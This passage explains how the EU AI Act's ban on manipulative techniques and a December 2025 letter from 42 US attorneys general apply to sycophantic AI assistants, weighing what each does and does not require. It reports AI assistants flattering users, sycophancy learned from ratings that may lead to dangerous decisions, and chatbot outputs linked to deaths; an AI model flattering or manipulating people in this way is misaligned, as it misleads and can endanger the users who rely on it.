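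These conditions exclude most of the ways an assistant can leave someone misinformed. An assistant that overpraises a poem probably causes no significant harm. One that gives the wrong drug dose by mistake may cause great harm, but it hasn't used a manipulative technique. Sycophancy that leads to a dangerous decision is harder to classify. The Act's introductory text explains that a company need not intend the harm, but the technique must still be "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". It is unclear whether flattery that a model learned from user ratings qualifies.

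The Act also concerns decisions rather than beliefs. An assistant could manipulate someone into a true belief without breaking Article 5(1)(a), provided no significant harm was likely. The article does not require an assistant to correct a false belief the user already holds.

The most direct official demand in the United States came in December 2025, when 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies calling for stronger safeguards and quality control (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). Attorneys general are the states' chief legal officers and can sue companies under state law. According to Inside Investigator, they wrote of a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and threatened possible civil and criminal prosecution.

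MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that the letter went to 13 companies and linked chatbots to a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicides of two teenagers, among other deaths. The attorneys general also asked for independent audits to check models for sycophantic and delusional outputs.

According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the attorneys general consider such outputs to be "dark patterns", a term for designs that trick or pressure people into choices. They warn that companies may be liable for these outputs under existing state laws, which include duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. They expect companies to comply when they design a product and to keep monitoring it for compliance after its release.

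The letter sets out how 42 officials interpret laws that mostly predate chatbots, and a court could disagree with them. Even on their interpretation, a company's duty is to avoid and warn about harmful outputs, which is narrower than a duty to make its users' beliefs more accurate. If a user mentions in passing that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant doesn't correct the mistake, neither Article 5 nor the attorneys general's letter gives grounds to object.
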